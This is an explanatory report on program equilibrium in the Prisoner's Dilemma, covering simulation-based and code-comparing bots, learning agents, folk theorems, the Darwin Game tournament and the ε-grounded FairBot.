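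The probability a player should assign to being a simulation can be controversial. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a predictor tosses a coin, then simulates the player on tails and guesses at random on heads, so it is right 75% of the time. *Halfing* gives heads and tails equal probability and then splits the tails half equally between the real player and the simulation, so the chance of being the simulation is 1/4. *Thirding* divides the expected number of simulations (1/2) by the expected number of copies of the player, including the real one (3/2), so the chance is 1/3.

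An opponent that predicts moves this way has r = 0.75, for which the best policy to fix in advance is to cooperate with probability 3/4. A program following this policy gains 3.25 points on average by returning C if it is the simulation, and loses 1.625 if it is real. Thirding gives a 1/3 chance of being the simulation and a 2/3 chance of being real, so the expected gain equals the expected loss, and a causal reasoner who accepts thirding has no reason to depart from the best policy. Under halfing, defecting is better whenever the policy's probability of cooperating is above zero.

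Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that causal reasoning with thirding beliefs can always support the best advance policy if all the dependence comes from exact copies. Cooper and colleagues extend this to cases where no simulation takes place. In one example, Dorothea faces a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who wakes and chooses twice, with no memory of the other awakening. Dorothea believes that Theodora's chance of cooperating varies with her own along a particular curve, which is the same curve that would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea on each awakening and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea can therefore reason as though she were one of seven equally likely copies, six of them simulations. The general result covers any differentiable relationship, but it is local, so it also accepts policies that no small change would improve,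 even if a very different policy would earn more.

The argument works only if the simulated copy cares about the real player's payoff. *Simulation argument meets decision theory* describes a case in which the original and her copies each benefit only from their own payoffs. A person can press a button that creates 1,000 simulated copies of her, each facing what looks like the same choice. She gets 1 unit of utility if she presses it and 0.9 if she doesn't, while a copy gets 0.2 for pressing and 0.1 for not pressing. If the simulated copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma likewise cared only about its own run, it would gain nothing from the match and have no reason to return C. A programmer can avoid this problem by writing the goal as "maximise the player's score in the actual match", which gives the copy the same goal as the original.

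The argument also fails if the copy can detect the simulation, for example from a clock or a missing file. If the opponent predicts the move by reading the code, there may be no simulated copy that the program could be. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the player might still identify with the prediction, because it behaves exactly as the player does. This is a stronger claim than saying that the player is uncertain which of two running programs it is.

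An opponent might cooperate only if the program's chance of cooperating is exactly 1, so a tiny change in policy makes a large difference. Cooper and colleagues proved that no theory about which copy one might be makes causal reasoning support the best policy in every problem with jumps like this. They assume only that the theory gives some probability to every exact copy that might exist and none to situations that cannot occur.

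### When the player can simulate the predictor

More computing power can make a player worse off. Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem now called *agent simulates predictor*. The predictor cannot run the player but understands in general terms how the player reasons, while the player has enough computing power to run the predictor in full.

1. The player simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full.
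2. The player now treats the contents as settled, and so takes both boxes.
3. The predictor can work out that a player of this kind will take both boxes, without simulating anything. It leaves the opaque box empty.

In Newcomb's problem, a player that simulates the predictor and then takes both boxes gets $1,000. A player with too little computing power to do this might have taken one box and gotten $1 million. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a similar opponent would defect against any program that it expects to simulate it and then defect. That program would earn 100 points over 100 rounds, while one that obviously always cooperates would earn 300.

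Updateless decision theory, which was meant to handle predictors well, can also fail here. Once the program has deduced the prediction, it treats the prediction as the same for every output it considers. In formal versions of the problem, where both sides search for proofs, the result depends on what the player can prove. A player that can prove the predictor reasons correctly takes one box. A player that can search further but cannot prove this derives the prediction directly and takes both.

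*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a related example by Soares and Fallenstein. A human and a program that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human, knowing only that the program predicts well, writes 9, and the program predicts this and writes 1.

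A common reply is that predictability works as a commitment. The human's 9 removes the program's other options, much as a driver in the game of Chicken wins by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. One commenter notes that even a rock on the accelerator would win at Chicken. Another warns that making oneself simpler to gain this advantage has the same difficulties as any other commitment, in particular that the opponent has to be able to see it.

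Only part of this applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the number game and in Chicken, the best reply to an aggressive opponent is to give way, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the best reply to D is D, so a program gains nothing by being predictably hostile. It can gain by being predictably cooperative, but only if the opponent rewards the cooperation it predicts. A program that takes a second to run is also a better partner for the simulator than one that exceeds the time limit.

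### What a learning program settles on

A program may learn from its payoffs instead of having a decision theory written into it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that estimate a value for each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. Their payoffs depend on both the action they take and their *policy*, meaning their probabilities of taking each action. In one of the paper's examples, driving carefully may be the better choice for a self-driving car on any one day, but if other drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it more.

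They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be *ratifiable*. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is at least as good as any other, given that the learner follows that policy. In a symmetric game where the opponent follows the same policy as the learner, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium if both sides use it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only ratifiable policy is to always defect.

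Suppose the simulator makes a fresh random draw each time it runs the learner. If the learner cooperates 95% of the time, so does the simulator, and the learner estimates that cooperating earns 2.85 points a round and defecting earns 4.8. It will therefore defect more often. By the time it cooperates only 5% of the time, the estimates are 0.15 and 1.2, so defecting still looks better. By following the higher estimate, the learner has gone from earning nearly 3 points a round to about 1.

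The result is the opposite if the simulator also copies the random draw. Each C then earns 3 and each D earns 1, so the learner finds that cooperating earns more. Bell and colleagues note that a predictor forecasting the action itself with fixed accuracy creates an ordinary learning problem. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because someone with the source code may know a program's probabilities without knowing its next draw.

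The theorem applies only to learners whose policies converge, and some never do. For example, a learner might keep a running average of its payoff for each move, play the move with the higher average, and try the other one more and more rarely. While it is cooperating, its rare defections earn about 5 points each, which eventually raises the average for defection above 3. It then switches to defecting, earns 1 point per round, and the average falls back below 3. Such a learner can cooperate in almost every round without its policy ever converging, and Bell and colleagues' conditions on long-run frequencies allow this. But if it starts out defecting, its occasional attempts at cooperation earn almost nothing, so it keeps defecting.

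Learning can also take much longer than a hundred rounds. In one of Bell and colleagues' tests, learners had to find the right mixture of two actions. After 5,000 rounds, most had found it only if they reduced their random exploration slowly enough.

Other researchers have changed what the program learns or sees:

- Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, propose testing learners in environments that can simulate them and respond to what they would hypothetically do.
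- *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements a learner for small Newcomb-like problems that plans for the worst case among several possible environments, including ones that depend on its policy.
- *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) gives each program only a noisy number that shows how different the two programs are. Each cooperates if the number is below a threshold that its designer has chosen.

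In the similarity experiments, randomly initialized programs that took turns learning best replies usually ended up defecting against each other. Programs reached partial cooperation when they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random programs.

The same work proves that full cooperation is an equilibrium for one simple kind of noise, but with a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5. If a designer lowers their program's threshold slightly, it defects more often, and the opponent's defection rate rises by half as much. The designer then gains 2 points for every 3 lost if the temptation payoff is 4, but gains 4 for every 3 lost if it is 5. This kind of noise therefore would not support full cooperation with the payoffs used here.

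### The cost and value of simulating

Running another program takes time and computing power, so an opponent has to decide whether simulation is worthwhile. Kovařík and colleagues measure the value of simulation as the extra payoff a player gets from knowing the other's move before choosing a reply. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, this value is zero, because the best reply to either move is D. An opponent that simulated the player and then played its best reply would always defect. The simulator in this section gets mutual cooperation only because it copies a C even though it could earn 5 by defecting. Its owner has to commit to that rule before play.

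In the 100-round match, most of the simulations are unnecessary. Against ordinary grim trigger, the best reply is to defect only in round 100, which leaves grim trigger with 297 points. Suppose instead the opponent plays grim trigger for 98 rounds and then, in each of the last two, simulates the player's current move and copies it if the player has never defected. The player's best plan is then to cooperate throughout, which scores 300 points, while the best plan that includes a defection scores 298. The opponent also scores 300, minus the points it loses for running two simulations, so it does better than 297 if it loses less than 1.5 points per simulation. If it simulated all 100 rounds, it would have to lose less than 0.03 points per simulation.

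Simulation is worth more when knowing the other player's move changes the best reply, as in Kovařík and colleagues' example of Alice and the company's AI. They proved that if the only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulator can't trust the other player, sufficiently cheap simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both. Lowering the price doesn't necessarily make the simulator simulate more often. If a test costs $3,500 instead of $7,000, Alice still tests the AI five times out of six, but the company defects 3.5% of the time instead of 7%. The company has to defect just often enough to make the test worth its price to Alice. Her rate of testing depends only on the company's payoffs, which the price doesn't affect.

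In other games, simulation makes one or both players worse off. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. In another of the paper's examples, two partners could earn 100 each from a joint business, and one of them protects the profits with a four-letter password. If the other partner can easily simulate the owner's choice of password, they can steal the money, so the owner refuses to start the business.

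These results assume that the simulation is always accurate and that the simulated program is the one that will play. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other side might hand over fake source code or change the program after sharing it.

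## A program that cooperates only with its exact copy

Simulating an opponent takes computing time, and two programs that simulate each other may never return a move. A program that can read code has a cheaper test available, which is to check whether the opponent's code is identical to its own:

```
def clique_bot(opponent_source, history):
    if opponent_source == my_source:
        return C
    return D
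```

Cooper and colleagues call this program CliqueBot. It ignores the history, so it makes the same move in every round of a match. It also always halts, because it compares the opponent's code as text instead of running it.

Preston McAfee described the program in an unpublished 1984 article. Howard called it MIRROR in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), and learned of McAfee's article only when his own was about to go to print. Rubinstein described it again in 1998, and Tennenholtz made it the starting point of a general theory in 2004.

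Howard imagined a tournament in which each program reads the code of every other entrant and plays one round against it. With five MIRRORs and five programs that always defect, each MIRROR scores 13 points and each defector scores 9. Howard's payoff for mutual cooperation is 2. If it were the 3 used in this report, each MIRROR would score 17.

### How a program can contain its own code

The sketch above doesn't explain where `my_source` comes from. A designer can't simply paste the program's text into the program, because the pasted text makes the program longer and so no longer matches the whole. The solution is to store the text once and use it twice. These two lines of Python are a complete CliqueBot for a single round:

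```
t = 't = %r\ndef play(opponent): return "C" if opponent == t %% t else "D"'
def play(opponent): return "C" if opponent == t % t else "D"
```

The string `t` is a copy of the program with a gap, marked `%r`, where `t` itself belongs. The expression `t % t` fills the gap with `t` in quotation marks, which produces the full text of both lines. A program that reproduces its own text in this way is a *quine*.

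Howard wrote his version in English and in BASIC. The BASIC program has 18 lines of instructions, followed by 18 lines of data that repeat them. It compares the opponent's program with this data line by line. It uses the data first to check the opponent's instructions, then again, with the word DATA in front, to check the opponent's data. If every line matches, it prints "Same Program".

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computability, guarantees that designers can always write self-referring programs of this kind. *Loebian cooperation version 2* uses it to define programs that refer to each other as well as to themselves. This construction is unnecessary if the game gives each program its own code as an input, as Cooper and colleagues assume.

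### Why two CliqueBots are in equilibrium

Suppose the opponent has submitted CliqueBot, and call its text A. A designer who also submits A gets 3 points, because both programs find a match and cooperate. If the designer submits any other text, the opponent's program finds a mismatch and defects, so the designer gets at most 1 point. A is therefore the only best reply to A, and two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium.

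Over 100 rounds, the same argument gives 300 points for submitting A and at most 100 for submitting anything else.

| Program submitted | Points against tit-for-tat | Points against CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 104 | 300 |
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 99 |
| C for 99 rounds, then D | 302 | 1 |
| Always D | 104 | 100 |

Tit-for-tat can only punish a defection in a later round, so it cannot punish one in round 100, the last round. CliqueBot can deter that defection because it compares its opponent's code with its own before round 1 and defects if they differ. A program written to defect in round 100 needs an instruction to do so, which makes its code different from CliqueBot's. This argument holds for any match length and discount factor.

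A program that sees only past moves takes much longer to recognise its copy. Howard mentions an entry by J. Graaskamp in one of Axelrod's tournaments that used its opponent's first 56 moves to check whether the opponent was a copy of itself.

CliqueBot is a poor reply to some cooperative programs. The simulator in the previous section copies the player's current move, so a program that always cooperates gets 300 points against it. CliqueBot defects because the simulator's code differs from its own, the simulator copies the defection, and both get 100 points.

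### What the commitment requires

A designer who submits CliqueBot makes a *conditional* commitment, fixing its response to each program the opponent might submit. An unconditional commitment to cooperate would earn nothing, because the opponent's best reply is to defect.

The usual argument for defecting still applies to the choice of move. When the codes match, the opponent will cooperate, so returning D would earn 5 points instead of 3. But CliqueBot has no instruction to compare these payoffs. A designer could add one, but then its code would no longer match the opponent's. If both designers added the same instruction, the codes would match again and both programs would defect.

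The commitment works only if the opponent's program can read the code that will play. A designer who could show CliqueBot's text and then run "always defect" would get 5 points a round. A designer who could replace the program after the comparison would get the same, so the commitment must also be irrevocable.

Over 100 rounds, CliqueBot's designer may also want to stop punishing programs that aren't exact copies. CliqueBot gets 104 points against tit-for-tat, but its designer could get 302 by switching to a program that cooperates until the last round. An opponent who expected this switch would have less reason to submit an exact copy. The problem doesn't arise in a single round, because defecting is then the best reply to either move.

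Conditional commitments can also contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. The paper avoids this problem by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting move. CliqueBot meets this requirement because it responds to the opponent's text.

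In another of their examples, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, and a flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Each spouse can also play without a lawyer, and then the other side cannot see their move in advance. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other option, whatever the other spouse does. CliqueBot has no such guarantee in a full program game, because the other side could submit something like the simulator.

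### The folk theorems

Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes that programs like CliqueBot can support. A *folk theorem* describes the full set of payoffs that players can get in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that a pair of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Some pair of moves, which the players may randomise independently, produces those payoffs on average.
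- Each player gets at least their minmax, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The proof extends the comparison in CliqueBot to two different programs.

1. Choose a pair of moves, possibly random, that gives the desired payoffs.
2. Write a program P that makes the first player's chosen move if the opponent's text is Q, and otherwise makes the move that holds the opponent to their minmax. Write Q in the same way, with P as the text it looks for. Howard had already noted that two such programs can recognise each other without recognising copies of themselves.
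3. A designer who submits anything else gets at most their minmax, so neither gains by changing programs.
4. No equilibrium can give a player less than their minmax, because the player could submit a program that guarantees it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "always defect" does this.

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) drops Tennenholtz's ban on loops and instead reduces the payoffs according to how long the programs run.

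The older folk theorem concerns repeated games. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues state in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* that sufficiently patient players can get any average of the payoffs in the table that gives each of them at least their minmax. The threat of future punishment deters deviation only if the players care enough about future payoffs. In a program equilibrium, the punishment can happen in the same round as the deviation.

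Repetition helps in games where the players do best by taking turns. In one such game, a player who fights gets 10 if the other relinquishes and 2 if both fight, and a player who relinquishes gets nothing. Taking turns gives each an average of 5. In a single round, if both randomise independently with the same probability of fighting, they make the same move at least half the time. Their best equal payoff is then 3.125, when each fights with probability 5/8.

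Kalai and colleagues get around this with a lottery that the two players control jointly. Each player submits a description of the lottery they want, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the descriptions match, the fractional part of the two numbers' sum determines the outcome. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which gives 0.3. If the players have agreed that the first one fights whenever the result is below 0.5, the first player fights and the second relinquishes. A player who picks a number uniformly at random makes the result uniform whatever number the other picks, so neither can bias the draw. If the descriptions differ, both players use their fallback moves, which they choose to hold each other to the minmax payoff.

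| | Repeated game | Tennenholtz | Kalai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers punishment | A past move | A different program | A different commitment |
| Rounds needed | Many | One | One |
| How players coordinate their moves | By taking turns | They randomise independently | By a joint lottery |
| Best equal payoff in the fighting game | 5 | 3.125 | 5 |

Players can reach the efficient outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma without the joint lottery. Mutual cooperation requires no randomising, and the other efficient outcomes, which favour one player, require only that player to randomise while the other cooperates.

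All three theorems allow many equilibria, including permanent defection, and give no reason to expect a particular one. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. The two are unlikely to pick the same contract by chance, but even a short, non-binding conversation beforehand would be enough.

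### One changed character

Two designers who want to cooperate can still fail if they write CliqueBot separately. Howard points out that adding a few spaces to one line, and to the matching line of data, creates a new program that cooperates only with its own copies. The original and the new version defect against each other, although they follow the same rule. Over 100 rounds, each gets 100 points instead of 300.

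If k versions are equally common in a large population, a CliqueBot meets its own version in one match out of k and averages 1 + 2/k points a round. That is 2 points with two versions and 1.2 with ten.

A designer can reduce the loss by making the punishment milder. In a single round, CliqueBot could cooperate with strangers 40% of the time. A program that always defects would then average 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6 points against it, still less than the 3 an exact copy would get. Two slightly different versions of this milder CliqueBot would average 2.04 points each instead of 1. But against a program that always defects, the milder CliqueBot would average only 0.6 points, down from 1.

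Over 100 rounds, the punishment can be much milder still. Suppose the program always cooperates with an exact copy, but plays tit-for-tat against any other program for 98 rounds and then defects twice. By the earlier calculation for tit-for-tat, no other program can get more than 298 points against this fallback, so an exact copy is still the only best reply. Two versions that differ by a space now get 98 × 3 + 2 = 296 points each. The program also gets 300 against ordinary tit-for-tat, compared with CliqueBot's 104. In a long match of known length, a designer can therefore keep CliqueBot's deterrent to last-round defection without giving up much cooperation with other programs.

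Other designs respond to an opponent's behaviour instead of the wording of its code. Some simulate the opponent, and others look for a proof that it cooperates, as in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

Howard suggested comparing only the part of the code that chooses the move in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programs could then differ in everything else and still cooperate. But the comparison must also establish that the matching part actually chooses the move, which can be difficult.

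### The Darwin Game

A group of programmers ran into this difficulty in a 2020 tournament on the forum LessWrong. *The Darwin Game* (2020) gives the rules. Each entrant started with 100 copies of their program, and the organiser paired programs at random. On each turn, both programs chose a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored the number it chose; otherwise, neither scored. A match lasted at least 100 turns, and the programs had no information about when it would end. Each entrant's share of the points in one round became their share of the programs in the next.

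This game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the best reply depends on the other player's number. Two programs that both choose 3 get nothing, while two that take turns choosing 2 and 3 average 2.5 points each. Programs could read their opponents' code. Two copies of the same entry automatically got 2.5 points each per turn, so entrants did not need CliqueBot to make their own copies cooperate. They still had to find a way to cooperate with other people's programs.

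Entrants could make agreements before the tournament, and Vanilla_cabs organised a group that needed at least six members. Each member submitted a program called CloneBot, which contained shared code for recognising and cooperating with the other members, followed by a "payload" that the member wrote. Before cooperating, a CloneBot checked that the opponent's code up to the payload was identical to its own and that every line of the payload began with at least eight spaces. The indentation rule was meant to keep the payload from taking over the rest of the program.

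One member, Multicore, joined the group to betray it. After more than eight hours of work, Multicore found a character that the checking code treated as a line break but Python did not, and used it to replace the line breaks after a comment in the shared code. The lines still passed the check, but Python skipped them as part of the comment and ran Multicore's own code instead. The resulting program, MimicBot, cooperated with the clones until an agreed "showdown" round and treated them like any other opponent after that. It also simulated simple opponents to find the most profitable replies.

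MimicBot passed the group's official checking tool. Multicore gave it a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 30% chance of crashing or failing the check. Another entrant then ran a trial with eight programs over 160 rounds. Multicore's early lead disappeared as the weaker programs died out, and three programs finished with roughly equal shares. One run with only some of the entries is weak evidence of how much the betrayal helped. MimicBot's passing the check is better evidence that the group's agreement was insecure.

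Howard had compared his program to the *green-beard effect* in biology, in which one gene gives its carriers both a visible label and a tendency to help others with the label. A mutant with the label but not the tendency can exploit the rest. MIRROR is safe from such mutants because its label is the entire program. The CloneBots used only part of the program as a label, so that members could write their own payloads, and MimicBot copied the label without the behaviour.

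### Cooperating with similar programs

A program that cooperates only with its exact copy will defect against a copy with one extra space. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* uses a less strict test, based on a similarity score that a trusted mediator could supply. In the simplest model, each designer sets a threshold, and the program cooperates if its score is no greater than that threshold. The score is the distance between the two designers' thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂, plus random noise that differs for each program. If there is no noise and both thresholds are zero, each program cooperates only with an exact match, like CliqueBot.

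Suppose the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, and the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4. The distance is 1/4, so the first program cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4 and the second if its noise is at most 1/2. Their chances of cooperating are therefore 25% and 50%.

This kind of noise supports full cooperation with a temptation payoff of 4, but only partial cooperation with 5. If both designers choose a threshold θ between 0 and 1, each program cooperates with probability θ. A designer who lowers their threshold by a small amount x reduces their own program's chance of cooperating by 2x and the opponent's by x. With a temptation payoff of 5, this changes the designer's average payoff by x(3θ − 2) − 2x², which is always a loss if θ is at most 2/3. Larger reductions lose too, and raising the threshold only makes the opponent defect more often. In the most cooperative equilibrium with equal thresholds,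 both programs cooperate two-thirds of the time and average about 2.56 points.

The main theorem is another folk theorem. For any pair of strategies that gives both players at least their minmax payoffs, some measure of difference makes those strategies an equilibrium. The proof uses a score that is 0 if the players submit two particular programs and 1 otherwise. Each program plays its strategy if the score is 0 and punishes the other player if it is 1. Whoever calculates the score therefore does the comparison that CliqueBot does itself. The theorem shows how little information the programs need, but it doesn't show that a natural measure of similarity would be enough to support these equilibria.

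A second theorem addresses the large number of equilibria. It shows that an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for both. The theorem assumes a symmetric game and a measure that treats both players alike, gives its lowest scores to copies, and reveals little about programs that are very different. It also requires that a player gain the same amount by defecting whatever the opponent does. This holds with a temptation payoff of 4, where the gain is always 1, but not with 5, where the gain is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

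The learning experiments used neural networks and a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a move is a mathematical function and a player can cooperate to any degree. Each player scores −1 for full mutual cooperation and −5 for full mutual defection. Each network received a noisy measure of how much the two networks' outputs differed.

In the 26 runs without initial training in cooperation, the average score was −5.26. Cooperating with similar programs benefits a network only if its opponent already does the same, and training is unlikely to produce such a complicated rule by chance. When the networks first trained against copies of themselves and random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average over all 28 was −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation, and the two networks' scores typically differed by about 0.04.

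The networks cooperated almost fully after the initial training, but cooperated less once they began adapting to each other. The researchers suspect that training against random opponents sometimes made the networks cooperate too readily with programs that weren't very similar to them. A trained opponent that defects may look much more like a copy than a random network does.

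## A program that simulates its opponent and copies the result

CliqueBot defects against a program that differs from it by one space. Running the opponent and copying its move avoids this problem, but two programs that do so simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stopped the loop by making the program cooperate outright with a small probability ε:

```
def grounded_fairbot(opponent):
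    if random() < epsilon:
        return C
    return opponent(grounded_fairbot)
```

This is the *ε-grounded FairBot*. Oesterheld compares it to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent. Before the paper, a 2013 comment on an online forum gave essentially the same program, and a later comment described NicerBot, which gets the opponent's chance of cooperating from a hypothetical oracle instead of running the opponent's code.

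### Why two copies halt

Suppose ε = 0.1 and two copies, A and B, play a single round. A draws 0.63, which is above 0.1, so it runs B. The simulated B draws 0.41 and runs A. This second A draws 0.07 and returns C without running anything. The simulated B copies that C, and the real A copies the simulated B. The real B runs a separate chain of simulations, which also ends in C.

A chain contains at least k simulations with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. This probability approaches zero as k grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. Summing it over k ≥ 1 gives the mean number of nested simulations, (1 − ε)/ε, which is nine for each player when ε = 0.1.

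The two programs don't have to match. If they use different values of ε, or differ in their spacing, every chain still ends in a C. Only one of them needs to stop at random, so the grounded FairBot also cooperates with the simulator from the earlier section. With ε = 0.1, the average results of a single round are:

| Opponent | Opponent's chance of C | Grounded FairBot's chance of C | Grounded FairBot's points | Opponent's points |
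|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another grounded FairBot | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Always C | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| C half the time | 50% | 55% | 2.175 | 2.425 |
| Always D | 0% | 10% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| CliqueBot | 0% | 10% | 0.9 | 1.4 |

### The best reply

Let p be the probability that the opponent's program cooperates when it faces the grounded FairBot. The run in the match and the run in the simulation use separate random draws, so p is all that matters about the opponent. The grounded FairBot cooperates with probability

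q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

The opponent gets 3 points when both cooperate, 5 when only the grounded FairBot does, and 1 when neither does. Its average is therefore

3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

Full cooperation (p = 1) earns 3. Full defection (p = 0) earns 1 + 4ε, which is less than 3 if ε is below 1/2. But some mixture of the two might do better than either. Substituting for q turns the average into

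1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

This curve peaks at p = (3 − 5ε)/(2(1 − ε)). Full cooperation is the best reply only when that peak is at p = 1 or higher, which requires ε ≤ 1/3.

| ε | Mean nested simulations | Points for always C | Points for always D | Best p | Points at best p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.83 | 3.017 |
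| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 3 | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |

The lower bound comes from rare defections. A program that rarely defects gains 2 points when it defects in the match. It loses 3 points when it defects in the grounded FairBot's simulation, which runs only with probability 1 − ε. Rare defections don't raise its expected score if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, which again gives ε ≤ 1/3.

When ε is at most 1/3, two grounded FairBots are a program equilibrium, because each gets 3 points and no other program could get more against either of them. With a smaller ε, the program loses less to programs that always defect, but the chains of simulations are longer.

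In a 100-round match, the program can run its opponent on the current history before each move, so it can detect a defection planned for round 100 in time to copy it. With ε = 0.1, an opponent that cooperates 99 times and then defects scores an average of 99 × 3 + 1.4 = 298.4 points, compared with the 302 it would score against tit-for-tat. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate in every round, which earns 300.

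The forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* objects that NicerBot is not a best reply to itself. It describes NicerBot as cooperating with a probability ε higher than its opponent's. NicerBot would then always cooperate with an opponent that defects with probability ε, and that opponent would average 3 + 2ε points. The objection doesn't apply to Oesterheld's program, which defects against the same opponent with probability ε(1 − ε), or 9% at ε = 0.1.

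### What the program inherits from tit-for-tat

Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating beats always defecting if δ is at least 1/2, and is the best reply if δ is at least 2/3. Substituting 1 − ε for δ turns these thresholds into the two upper bounds on ε, 1/2 and 1/3.

To see why, suppose a player cooperates with probability p in every round against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat cooperates in round 1 and with probability p in each later round. In a discounted average, the first round has weight 1 − δ and all later rounds together have weight δ. If δ = 1 − ε, the player's average payoff equals the formula above.

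The correspondence covers only players who cooperate with the same probability every round. Alternating between D and C averages 3.125 points a round against tit-for-tat with δ = 0.6, but no program gets more than 3.017 against the grounded FairBot with ε = 0.4, because it can't time its move in the match to follow its move in the simulation.

The same method converts other strategies for the repeated game into programs for a single round. The strategy needs an opening move and a rule for answering the opponent's last move:

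```
def grounded_bot(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return opening_move
    return answer(opponent(grounded_bot))
```

Oesterheld proved that such programs inherit properties of the strategies they are built from. Any opposing program's average score against `grounded_bot` equals the discounted average score that some player would get against the original strategy. So if no player can average more than 3 points against that strategy, no program can average more than 3 against the bot.

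In an interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of exploitability, meaning how far an opponent can get ahead. No opponent can finish a match more than 5 points ahead of tit-for-tat. Multiplying those 5 points by the first round's weight, ε = 0.1, gives 0.5 points, the gap between 1.4 and 0.9 in the first table.

### Why more simulations cause trouble

Many strategies depend on more than the opponent's last move. Grim trigger uses the whole history. *Win-stay, lose-switch*, which repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise, also uses its own last move. A program could try to get this information by simulating both itself and its opponent, but then each run would start two more.

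Cooper and colleagues calculated what happens if a program runs two simulations with probability 1 − ε and every simulated program does the same. At ε = 0.1, the average number of simulations is 1.8 at the first level, 3.24 at the second and 5.83 at the third. The program halts with probability ε/(1 − ε), or about 11%.

The same difficulty arises in three-player games, where a player may want to simulate both of the others. Simulating just one is sometimes enough. In one three-player dilemma, with different payoffs from those used here, each cooperator gives everybody 1 point and each defector keeps 2. Simulating one other player, chosen at random, and copying the result is an equilibrium in that game if ε is at most 1/3.

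Copying a random player fails when the punishment must target the player who defected. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 points or keep 8 for themselves. Player 1 can only transfer 3 points from one of them to the other. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection. Player 2 may have defected first, or may be punishing player 3 for a defection in a deeper simulation. Player 1 can't tell which, and taking points from the wrong player would give them to the original defector.

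### Shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues' solution is to make all the simulations stop at the same point. Suppose every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program then works as follows:

1. It finds the first number on the list that is below ε. If T numbers come before it, the program treats the current move as its move in round T + 1 of an imaginary match.
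2. If T = 0, it plays its opening move.
3. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened lists. Removing the first T numbers gives everybody's moves in round 1, removing T − 1 gives round 2, and so on up to round T.
4. It applies its strategy to this history and returns the result.

If ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.52, 0.83, 0.31, 0.04, the fourth number is the first below 0.1, so the programs choose moves for round 4. Removing the first three numbers leaves a list that begins with 0.04, on which they play round 1. Removing only the first two leaves a list that begins with 0.31, on which they play round 2, and so on. A simulated program cannot detect how many numbers its caller removed, so it cannot determine whether its move is the real one.

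This method allows any number of players and any strategy that a program can calculate, including grim trigger. A naive version is very slow because it repeats the same simulations. In round 10, two programs would each run 3⁹ − 1 = 19,682 simulations, counting those inside other simulations, but only 18 of them would be different, because there are two programs and nine earlier rounds. If the programs store their results, the average running time is finite and grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε.

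Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for these programs. It covers any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their moves and that give each player more than their minmax. If ε is small enough, some set of these programs is an equilibrium with those payoffs. In the fighting game from the previous section, for instance, the shared list can determine who fights, so both players can average 5. Unlike CliqueBot, these programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike.

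The players still have to agree on a source of random numbers and on ε. Filan points out that there are many public sources and many ways to use them. Oesterheld accepts this as a drawback. Programs with slightly different values of ε still halt, but they no longer correspond to players in a single repeated match.

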